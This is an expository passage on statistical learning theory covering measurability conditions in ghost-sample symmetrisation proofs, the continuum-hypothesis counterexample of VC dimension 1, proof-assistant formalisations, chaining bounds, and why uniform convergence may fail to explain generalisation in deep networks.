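Vapnik and Chervonenkis assume that the one-sample and two-sample suprema are measurable. For their necessary and sufficient condition, they also assume that the number of labellings of a sample is a measurable function of the sample. In *Measurability in the Fundamental Theorem of Statistical Learning*, Krapp and Wirth (2024) go through a modern proof line by line to find where it uses such assumptions. They call a class well-behaved if each hypothesis is measurable and both suprema are measurable for all large enough n. For well-behaved classes, they prove that some learner succeeds if and only if the VC dimension is finite.

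### A class of VC dimension 1 that breaks the theorem

The standard counterexample assumes the continuum hypothesis, which states that every infinite set of real numbers is either countable or as large as the whole real line. The usual axioms of set theory neither prove nor refute it. The hypothesis implies that we can arrange the numbers from 0 to 1 in a new order, written ≺, in which every number has only countably many predecessors and every non-empty set has a first element. This order is unrelated to the numbers' size, and nobody can write it down explicitly.

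Let x be uniform between 0 and 1, and let every label be 1. For each number r, the hypothesis h_r predicts 1 on r and its predecessors, and 0 elsewhere. We also include the rule that always predicts 1, so the class contains a perfect hypothesis. Like thresholds, the class has VC dimension 1 because no hypothesis predicts 1 on the later of two points and 0 on the earlier.

Each h_r predicts 1 on only countably many inputs, which have total probability zero, so its true risk is 1. But a sample is finite, so one of its inputs comes last in the new order. If r is that input, h_r predicts 1 on the whole sample and has training error 0. The uniform deviation is therefore 1 for every training sample, whatever its size. For ordinary thresholds with n = 10,000, the argument of Blumer and colleagues guaranteed with probability 0.95 that a hypothesis with no training errors has a true risk of at most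 0.0039, whereas here the true risk is always 1.

(In Ben-David's printed version, h_r leaves out r itself, so the learner misclassifies the last training input. Including the end point repairs this.)

**The two-sample event has no probability.** When n = 1, there is one training input x and one ghost input x′. Some hypothesis is right on x and wrong on x′ exactly when x ≺ x′. If we fix x, all but countably many values of x′ satisfy this, so the probability over x′ is 1, and so is its average over x. If we fix x′ instead, only countably many values of x satisfy it, so the probability over x is 0, and so is its average over x′. If the event were measurable, these two averages would be equal by Fubini's theorem, so the event is not measurable.

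**Where the proof goes wrong.** With n = 10,000 and ε = 0.5, the first step of the proof seems to work. Every S is bad, and the hypothesis h₀ that ends at the last training input has ghost error 1 with probability 1. So the two-sample event has value 1 when we average over S′ first and then over S.

The counting is also correct. The 20,000 pooled inputs have at most 20,001 labellings. For any fixed pooled sample, at most a fraction 20,001 exp(−nε²/8) of the swaps make some hypothesis's ghost error exceed its training error by more than ε/2. This bound is less than 10⁻¹³¹.

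The proof goes wrong when it equates the probability of the event with its average over swaps. This event has no joint probability, only iterated averages that depend on which sample we average over first. A swap exchanges an input we average over first with one we average over second, so it can change the result. For n = 1, the swap turns x ≺ x′ into x′ ≺ x, and the iterated average falls from 1 to 0.

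The two-sample supremum can fail to be measurable even when the one-sample supremum is measurable, so both need checking. Here the one-sample supremum is measurable because it is always 1. The two-sided two-sample supremum is also measurable for n = 1, since it equals 1 whenever x and x′ differ, but it is not measurable for n ≥ 2. For n = 2, for instance, its average depends on the order in which we average over the inputs. The result is 1 if we average over both ghost inputs and then both training inputs, but 1/2 if we average over one ghost input, then one training input, then the other ghost input, then the other training input.

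### Who found the example, and how much it matters

The example is usually credited to Durst and Dudley (1981), and Blumer and colleagues adapted it to learning in an appendix to their 1989 paper. *A Theory of Universal Learning* (2020) describes it as a standard example from empirical process theory and cites Dudley's textbook and Blumer and colleagues. Ben-David published the version above in 2015 and reports discovering it more than twenty years earlier.

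The example shows that uniform convergence and one way of minimising training error fail for this class, but not that the class is impossible to learn. In the case above, a learner that predicts 1 everywhere after seeing only 1s has true risk 0. Krapp and Wirth leave open whether, in their setting with noisy labels, a class of finite VC dimension can defeat every learner. They suggest starting from the example of Blumer and colleagues, since the class in that example is not learnable in that paper's model.

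No class in practical use behaves like this. A computer that stores inputs in 64 bits has finitely many possible inputs, and all sets of them are measurable. Krapp and Wirth also show that their theorem needs no measurability condition if every distribution considered is concentrated on finitely many points. But a theorem about "any class of finite VC dimension" on the real line needs a measurability condition, because without one the statement is false under the continuum hypothesis.

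### Ways to guarantee measurability

If H is countable, each supremum is a random variable because it is taken over countably many random variables. Countable classes include thresholds at rational cut-offs and any model whose parameters are stored on a computer.

A class H is universally separable if it has a countable subclass H₀ such that every h in H is the limit of a sequence from H₀ at every input. With zero–one predictions, the sequence eventually agrees with h at each input, and therefore on all the points of any finite sample, so its empirical risk eventually equals that of h. Its true risk converges to that of h by the dominated convergence theorem, which lets us exchange a limit and an expectation when the functions are bounded. The suprema over H and H₀ are therefore equal, and the countable case applies.

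Thresholds pass this test. Any cut-off a is the limit of a strictly decreasing sequence of rational cut-offs. An input x ≤ a is below all of them, and an input x > a is above all but finitely many, so the predictions converge to those of h_a.

No countable collection of hypotheses h_r from the well-ordered class can replace the whole class in the supremum. Together, the hypotheses in such a collection predict 1 on only countably many inputs. With probability 1 the training sample avoids all of these inputs, so every hypothesis in the collection has training error 1, equal to its true risk. The supremum of the gap between true risk and training error is then 0 over the collection but 1 over the whole class.

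Some papers state such conditions explicitly. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Rank-Independent Spectral Hypergraph Sparsification via Global-Dictionary Chaining*, use random signs to show that a small sample of a hypergraph's edges can preserve its energy. The chaining theorem they rely on requires a separable process and a measurable supremum. *From learnable objects to learnable random objects* (2025) has an appendix on the measurability assumptions behind the results it cites. It notes that one of these results, from Wainwright's textbook, has no measurability problem when the parameter space is countable or separable in a suitable metric.

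**Measurable parametrisation.** Some harmless classes are not universally separable. One example is the class of rules that predict 1 at a single point a and 0 elsewhere. A sequence of these rules can converge to the rule for a only if it eventually equals that rule, so H₀ would have to contain the whole class. But the rules can be parametrised by a, and the prediction 1[x = a] is a jointly measurable function of a and x.

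Pollard's permissible classes rely mainly on joint measurability, and their parameters must also come from a suitable space. The set of triples (a, S, S′) for which the hypothesis with parameter a has a large two-sample gap is measurable, because the gap is a finite sum of measurable functions. The two-sample event is the projection of this set onto the pairs (S, S′). Projections of Borel sets, the sets built from intervals by complements and countable unions, need not be Borel, but they are analytic. Every analytic set becomes measurable once we complete the distribution by declaring all subsets of probability-zero sets measurable. The well-ordered class is not jointly measurable, because the set of pairs (r, x) with x at or before r is not measurable.

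*Null Measurability at the Symmetrization Interface in VC Learning* proves that the one-sided symmetrisation step needs only measurability after completion, at least when the labels are a measurable function of the input. Its example uses an analytic set A that is not Borel. For each point of A, the class contains the rule that predicts 1 only at that point, and it also contains the rule that always predicts 0. When every label is 0 and n = 1, some rule is right on the training input x and wrong on the ghost input x′ exactly when x′ is in A and differs from x. This event is not Borel, because if it were, fixing x at a point outside A would show that A is Borel too. A proof that requires Borel events therefore excludes this class, even though symmetrisation works for it.

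Krapp and Wirth prove a learnability theorem for a large family of classes defined by formulas over the real numbers, including neural networks for binary classification with common activation functions such as ReLU and the sigmoid. The theorem assumes that the space of samples of size m is complete for every m, without any completion step. With continuous inputs, this assumption normally fails at m = 2. If A is a non-measurable set of observations and z is a single observation of probability zero, the pairs (a, z) with a in A lie inside a set of probability zero but don't form a measurable set in the product space. Krapp and Wirth acknowledge that products of complete spaces are generally not complete, and suggest completing each product space instead. The projection argument uses this completion for the two-sample event, and it covers any network whose output is jointly measurable in its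 weights and input.

**Outer probability.** The outer probability of an event, measurable or not, is the smallest probability of any measurable event that contains it. It is convenient for stating theorems, but using it does not repair the proof. The first step still holds and swaps preserve outer probability, but outer probabilities are not additive. In the counterexample with n = 1, the events x ≺ x′ and x′ ≺ x cannot both happen, yet each has outer probability 1. The average outer probability over the two swaps is therefore also 1, although for each pair of different inputs only one of the two swaps produces the event. For this reason, Van der Vaart and Wellner's standard treatment, which uses outer expectations, still requires the signed suprema to be measurable.

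### What a computer-checked proof has to assume

In a proof assistant such as Lean, a person or program writes each step in a formal language and the software checks it. An unstated condition shows up as a step that fails the check. Sonoda and colleagues (ITP 2026) used Lean 4 to check the whole proof, from random signs to a high-probability guarantee.

Their symmetrisation theorem is the identity that inserts random signs by pairwise swaps. They combine the resulting bound on the mean deviation with a checked proof of McDiarmid's inequality. If no function in the class exceeds b in absolute value, the result is

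P( uniform deviation ≥ 2 Rad_n + ε ) ≤ exp( −nε² / (2b²) ),

where both the deviation and the complexity include absolute values.

For zero–one loss with n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, setting b = 1 makes the last term 0.0245, twice the 0.0122 we found before. The theorem allows for losses between −1 and 1, so its limit on how much one observation can change the deviation is larger than necessary. Subtracting 1/2 from every loss leaves the deviation unchanged and lets us take b = 1/2, which brings the term back to 0.0122. The complexity must then be calculated for the shifted losses.

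There are two versions of the theorem. The first assumes that the class is countable, that each function is measurable, and that the bound b holds for all of them. The second replaces countability with three new conditions, and it also uses the bound b in one more place:

| Condition | What it is for |
|---|---|
| The parameter space is separable, meaning that it has a countable dense subset | Gives a countable subclass |
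| For each observation, the value of the function varies continuously with the parameter | Makes the signed suprema over the class and subclass equal |
| The same bound b holds for every function (as in the first version) | Allows the use of dominated convergence |
| The parameter space is first countable, so sequences are enough to test continuity | Dominated convergence applies to sequences |

The last two conditions are needed because the uniform deviation contains each function's population mean, which must also vary continuously with the parameter before we can restrict the supremum to the countable subset. Sonoda and colleagues describe this as the subtlest of the equalities they had to prove. The full set of conditions does not change the bound, but they could not find it stated as a lemma in the standard texts.

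Thresholds appear to violate the continuity condition, because h_a(x) jumps from 0 to 1 when a reaches x. We can apply the countable version to rational cut-offs and take limits, as before. Alternatively, we can redefine the neighbourhoods of a as the intervals that start at a and extend to the right. Then h_a(x) is continuous in a, the rational numbers are still dense, and sequences are still enough to test continuity, so the second version applies directly.

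Other conditions that need only a few words on paper also took work. Sonoda and colleagues report that each manipulation under an integral sign needed a new proof that the integral exists. They modelled the sample as n coordinates of a product space, so that independence followed from the construction. Language models helped with routine steps from mid-2025, but people designed the proof and wrote most of it.

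Several other groups have checked related results:

| Work | Proof assistant | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tassarotti and colleagues (2021) | Lean 3 | Threshold classifiers are learnable |
| Hirata (2025) | Isabelle/HOL | A no-free-lunch theorem |
| Affeldt and colleagues (2025) | Rocq | Concentration inequalities, including Hoeffding's and Bernstein's |
| Zhang, Lee and Liu (2026) | Lean 4 | Empirical process theory, including chaining |
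| *Null Measurability* (2026) | Lean 4 | The two-sample event is measurable after completion |

Thresholds are the simplest class in the subject, yet according to Sonoda and colleagues, the work on them had to include a proof that the learner's choice is a measurable function of the sample, which textbooks often assume. Krapp and Wirth avoid this condition by defining learning to require only that the set of samples on which the learner succeeds contains a measurable subset of probability at least 1 − δ.

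The last entry in the table belongs to a larger Lean library, *Formal Learning Theory Kernel*, whose documentation rejects the usual treatment of measurability as a side condition. An early form of that proof assumed that the two-sample event was Borel in the steps that integrate over it. Those steps had to be rewritten once the event was known to be measurable only after completion.

Lean checks that a conclusion follows from the stated assumptions. A reader still has to check whether those assumptions hold for a particular learner and its data.

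### A checklist for reading a ghost-sample proof

- The ghost sample is independent of the training sample, and each hypothesis has the same expected loss on both.
- The bad hypothesis depends on the training sample and not on the ghost sample.
- The proof shows how often the ghost error is close to its mean (nε² ≥ 2) or reaches it (a risk above 1/n).
- Swapping a pair leaves the joint distribution of the two samples unchanged, for all hypotheses at once.
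- Swaps do not change any list, cover, prior or penalty that the proof uses.
- The count covers all 2n pooled points, unless a second symmetrisation has removed the ghost sample.
- The loss is bounded, or has the moments that the concentration inequality requires.
- The one-sample and two-sample suprema are measurable, at least after completion.
- The final bound contains no quantity that depends on the ghost sample.
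- Results that the proof combines use the same definition of Rademacher complexity.

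## How much the argument gives away

A ghost-sample proof can lose accuracy in three ways. Symmetrisation, which replaces the population risk with errors on a second sample or with random signs, multiplies the bound on the uniform deviation by a constant. Counting labellings and adding up their failure probabilities multiplies the bound by a factor that grows slowly with n. The proof also covers every hypothesis in the class although the learner returns only one, which can make the bound useless.

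### Symmetrising costs a constant factor

Random signs gave the upper bound E G(S) ≤ 2 Rad_n(L). There is also a lower bound. Let D(S) = sup |R(h) − R_S(h)| be the uniform deviation. For losses between 0 and 1,

E D(S) ≥ ½ Rad_n(L) − 1/(4√n).

Mendelson proves a version with absolute values inside the complexity. For the version here, write σ̄ for the average of the n signs and split each signed average into two parts:

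(1/n) Σ σᵢ ℓ_h(zᵢ) = (1/n) Σ σᵢ (ℓ_h(zᵢ) − R(h)) + σ̄ R(h).

In the first part, R(h) is the mean of the ghost loss ℓ_h(zᵢ′), so by Jensen's inequality the expected supremum is at most E sup (1/n) Σ σᵢ (ℓ_h(zᵢ) − ℓ_h(zᵢ′)). The pairwise swaps that inserted the signs earlier now remove them, leaving E sup (R_S(h) − R_S′(h)). By the triangle inequality, this is at most 2 E D(S).

In the second part, R(h) is within ½ of ½, so σ̄ R(h) is at most σ̄/2 + |σ̄|/2. Since σ̄ has mean 0 and |σ̄| has mean at most 1/√n, adding the two parts gives Rad_n(L) ≤ 2 E D(S) + 1/(2√n), which rearranges to the claim.

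We can't drop the correction of order 1/√n, as a class of two hypotheses, one always right and one always wrong, shows. Their training errors equal their true risks on every sample, so D(S) = 0, but for n = 10,000 the class's complexity is 0.004. The correction disappears if every function in the class has mean zero, and Giessing proves the inequality for that case in a form that also covers powers and exponentials of the deviation.

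For thresholds with n = 10,000 and every label equal to 0, the lower bound is only 0.0015, while the expected uniform deviation is about 0.0087. The bound is more useful for rich classes. If a class can fit any labels, its complexity is ½ and its expected uniform deviation is at least 0.2475, so no proof could give a small uniform bound for it.

### An exact condition for uniform convergence

If D(S) exceeds ε with probability p, then the two-sample difference exceeds 2ε with probability at most 2p, as we showed earlier. Because the two samples are independent, the slightly sharper bound 1 − (1 − p)² = 2p − p² also holds.

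Vapnik and Chervonenkis use this to find exactly when uniform convergence holds for a given distribution. They define the entropy H(n) as the mean of log₂ N(S), where N(S) is the number of labellings the class produces on a sample S of size n. The uniform deviation tends to 0 in probability if and only if H(n)/n tends to 0.

**Why the condition is sufficient.** The number of labellings of a combined sample is at most the product of the numbers for its parts, so H(n)/n has a limit c. Vapnik and Chervonenkis show that log₂ N(S)/n is also close to c for nearly all large samples. If c = 0, the number of labellings of a typical pooled sample grows more slowly than any exponential in n, so its product with the factor exp(−nε²/8) in the union bound tends to zero.

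**Why it is necessary.** If c is positive, a typical pooled sample has exponentially many labellings. By the Sauer–Shelah bound, the class then shatters 2qn points of the pool, where q is a fixed fraction. When we deal the pool into two halves, about qn of these points land in each. Some hypothesis is wrong on all the shattered points in the ghost half and right on all those in the training half. We can choose it before dealing the remaining points, so its errors on those split about evenly between the halves. Its two error rates therefore differ by about q. For a small enough fixed ε, the probability of a two-sample difference above 2ε tends to 1. Then 2p − p² tends to 1, and so does p.

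When blood test results are continuous, H(n) for thresholds is log₂(n + 1). For n = 10,000, this is 13.3 bits, or 0.0013 bits per observation. For the class of all rules, H(n) is one bit per observation, so uniform convergence fails. If the laboratory reports whole numbers instead, the class of all rules gives 2ᵏ labellings of a sample with k distinct results, so H(n) is the expected number of distinct results. For any fixed distribution on the whole numbers, this grows more slowly than n, so uniform convergence holds even though the VC dimension is infinite.

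The speed of convergence in that example depends on the distribution. Mendelson shows that a rate valid for every distribution requires a finite VC dimension. If a class shatters 2n points and the distribution is uniform on them, some hypothesis is right on the whole training sample and wrong on all the other points, so the deviation is at least ½.

### Counting costs a logarithm

In 1956 Dvoretzky, Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved an inequality for thresholds that involves no counting, and in 1990 Massart found its best constant. Let F(a) be the probability that x ≤ a, and let F_S(a) be the fraction of the sample with x ≤ a. Then

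P( sup |F_S(a) − F(a)| > ε ) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²),

where the supremum is over all a. If every label is 0, F(a) and F_S(a) are the true risk and training error of h_a. The right-hand side is the same as in Hoeffding's inequality for a single hypothesis. With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, every threshold is therefore within 0.0136 of its true risk, the figure we found for the doctor's one cut-off. The 1971 bound gave 0.107.

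With other labels, h_a makes two kinds of mistake: on patients with label 0 at or below a, and on patients with label 1 above a. We can apply the inequality to each kind with failure probability δ/2 and add the two bounds, which gives 0.030. Some increase over 0.0136 is unavoidable, because if the labels are coin flips, the uniform deviation exceeds 0.0136 on about one sample in ten.

The 1971 bound is about eight times 0.0136. Keeping the count of 20,001 labellings but restoring the exponent −2nε² gives an ε of 0.026, so the weak exponent accounts for a factor of about four and counting for a factor of about two. The factor of four never gets much larger, and a larger ghost sample removes most of it. The factor due to counting grows like √(ln n), because the union bound does not account for the overlap between the failures of neighbouring cut-offs.

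Chaining takes account of this by reaching each hypothesis through a series of successively finer approximations. For thresholds, each signed sum is the sum of the first k signs for some k, and we can choose the approximations by writing k in binary. For example, 13 = 8 + 4 + 1, so we can split the sum of the first 13 signs into the first 8, the next 4 and the last 1.

Suppose n + 1 = 2ᵐ. The j-th binary digit of k contributes either nothing or the sum of a block of 2^(m−j) signs. There are 2^(j−1) possible blocks, so there are at most 2ʲ options. The expected maximum of N sums of b signs is at most √(2b ln N), so the expected maximum over all cut-offs is at most

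Σ √( 2 × 2^(m−j) × j ln 2 ) = √(2ᵐ) × √(2 ln 2) × Σ √( j/2ʲ ).

There are few long blocks, and the many short ones have sums that vary little. The last series therefore converges to about 4.15, so the complexity is at most about 4.9/√n, with no logarithm of n.

The constant in the chaining bound is poor. The exact complexity is 0.80/√n, and Massart's lemma, which uses a union bound, gives 2.15/√n for n = 10,000. The chaining bound is tighter than the lemma only for samples of more than about 10²⁰ observations. Giessing gets 2/√n from Lévy's inequality, but that proof relies on the thresholds being ordered.

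Chaining works for any class that has small enough covers. Let N(ε) be the smallest number of functions needed to approximate every loss in L to within a root-mean-square distance ε on the sample. Dudley's theorem states that

Rad_S(L) ≤ (C/√n) ∫ √( ln N(ε) ) dε,

where the integral runs over all ε > 0 and C is a constant. The number of labellings grows with n, but Haussler proved that for a class of VC dimension d, N(ε) has a bound that does not depend on n. The integral is then at most a constant times √d, which gives the bound of order √(d/n) quoted earlier. Mendelson calls the older method of taking one cover and applying the union bound "horribly loose".

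### Networks that fit random labels

A perfect estimate of the uniform deviation still says little about a learner that avoids the bad hypotheses in its class. Deep neural networks made this a practical problem. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained standard networks on the CIFAR10 images, which belong to ten classes, and then trained them again after replacing every label with a random one. They kept the same training settings. These are the accuracies without weight decay or data augmentation:

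| Network | Parameters | Test, true labels | Training, random labels | Test, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| One hidden layer of 512 | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

On ImageNet, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of about a million random labels from 1,000 categories. With weight decay, which penalises large weights, some networks still fitted random labels, but AlexNet did not. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can produce any labelling of n distinct inputs in d dimensions. For 50,000 colour images of 32 × 32 pixels, that is about 103,000 parameters.

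A bound based on the whole class is useless when the class can fit random labels. Symmetrisation does not cause this, since the reverse inequality implies that some networks in the class have training errors far from their true risks. The bound has to cover those networks, even though training on true labels does not find them.

### Keeping only what the algorithm outputs

The natural remedy is to shrink the class to the hypotheses that the algorithm returns. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, first looked at bounds meant to do this through the size of the weights. They trained five-layer networks on the MNIST digits, one example at a time. The test error fell like n^(−0.43), but two published bounds grew at least as fast as n^0.68. Doubling the data reduced the error by about a quarter and increased the bounds by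 about 60%. The bounds behaved better with larger batches.

They then constructed a problem in which even the smallest possible class fails. Each input has a signal part, 2yu, where y is the label (1 or −1) and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. It also has a noise part with D independent Gaussian coordinates of variance 32/D. The algorithm takes one gradient step from zero, so its weights are 2nu on the signal part and the sum of yᵢ times the i-th noise vector on the noise part.

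When n = 10,000 and D = 10 million, the signal contributes 4y to the score on a new input, and the noise contributes a random amount with standard deviation 1.01, so the classifier errs with probability about 0.00004. The weights contain a copy of each training input's noise vector, which adds about 32y to the score on that input, so the training error is 0.

Suppose we reverse the noise part of every training input and call the result S⁻. The copy in the weights then contributes −32y, the score is about −28y, and the classifier misclassifies every observation in S⁻. But S⁻ has the same distribution as S, because Gaussian noise is symmetric.

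A uniform guarantee with δ = 0.05 may exclude 5% of samples, but it must exclude the same ones for every hypothesis. S and S⁻ each have probability at most 0.05 of being excluded, so the guarantee covers both with probability at least 0.9. The bound must then be at least the gap between the error of h_S on S⁻, which is 1, and its true risk, which is 0.00004. The bound is therefore nearly 1, even for a class that contains only the algorithm's outputs.

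Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a trained network. They placed two classes on spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions and trained a network with 100,000 hidden units on 4,096 to 65,536 examples. The test error fell roughly like 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples. They then moved every training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match. The network misclassified all of these points, even when there were about 60,000 of them.

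These examples don't contradict the theorems showing that uniform convergence is necessary for learnability, because each example concerns one algorithm on one distribution, as *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) points out. Nagarajan and Kolter also leave open whether uniform convergence works for gradient descent with explicit regularisation, such as weight decay.

### Which ghost-sample arguments fail

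In the linear example, the training error can be far above the true risk, which is harmless, but it can't be far below, because nearly every classifier the algorithm returns has a true risk of about 0.00004. Nagarajan and Kolter therefore limit their theorem to two-sided bounds, but they note that existing techniques are hard to make purely one-sided.

Symmetrisation does not help here, even in its one-sided form. If we reverse the noise of a random half of the training inputs and train on the result, we get a classifier that errs on exactly that half of the original sample. The algorithm's outputs can therefore match nearly every random pattern of signs, so their Rademacher complexity is about ½ and the bound 2 Rad_n(L) is about 1. The bound is this large because it applies to the average deviation in both directions, so it can't be smaller than the larger of the two. Symmetrising loosens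 a bound on the two-sided deviation by only a constant factor, but it can make a bound on the one-sided deviation useless. The one-sided two-sample lemma doesn't help either, because some output errs on all of S′ and almost none of S.

Arguments that follow the algorithm itself can avoid the problem. If we hide one observation and train on the rest, the weights contain no copy of the hidden noise vector, so the leave-one-out identity gives the correct risk of 0.00004. Conditional mutual information gives a poor bound, 1.18, because the weights identify nearly every training input. The bound falls to about 0.03 if we count only the information in the zero–one losses, which are nearly all 0. An ordinary held-out test also works.

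### Replies and recent work

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, accept that the learned predictor may belong to no class with a small two-sided deviation. They compare it with a surrogate Q that does:

E(R(h_S) − R_S(h_S)) = E(R(h_S) − R(Q)) + E(R(Q) − R_S(Q)) + E(R_S(Q) − R_S(h_S)).

Only the middle term needs uniform convergence. One example from Negrea and colleagues is linear regression with more coefficients than observations, where the learner picks the shortest coefficient vector that fits the noisy data exactly. The surrogate is the vector the same method would return if the labels had no noise. They prove that the surrogates converge uniformly and the learned predictor has a small excess risk, under conditions that Bartlett and others had earlier placed on the inputs.

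Bounding the other two terms can still be the hard part of the proof. In the linear classification example, an obvious surrogate sets the noise weights to zero. This surrogate makes no mistakes, so the first term equals the whole risk of h_S, and we have to bound it by direct calculation. Nagarajan and Kolter had already objected that a bound for this simplified classifier does not fully explain why the original one generalises.

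More recent work also tries to avoid a fixed class. *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (Leroux, Marcus and Roger, 2026) describes bounds that cover only the parameters an algorithm visits during training. The failure above came from including classifiers that other samples would have produced. The set of visited parameters can change with the sample, so it need not include those classifiers. But the bounds need either a term for how strongly the set depends on the data or an assumption that the algorithm is stable. Li and Xu give each trained network its own complexity, though the version that uses only observed data relies on an unproved condition.

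Other authors replace the supremum with an average. *Deep lifts* (2026) studies networks drawn uniformly at random from those that fit the training data, so its results do not depend on a particular optimiser. *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (2026) expresses the expected gap as an average of self-influences, which measure how much each training example affects the network's output on that same example. Stability, the other classical explanation, may not cover every case either, and *A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems* (2026) looks for the limits of what stability can explain.

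In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) criticise explanations based on the idea that training tends to find simple networks among those that fit the data. Classical theory proves that a simple class has a small generalisation gap. The newer explanations instead rely on the simplicity of an individual network, measured for instance by the norm of its weights, and Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that no theorem connects this kind of simplicity to performance on new data.
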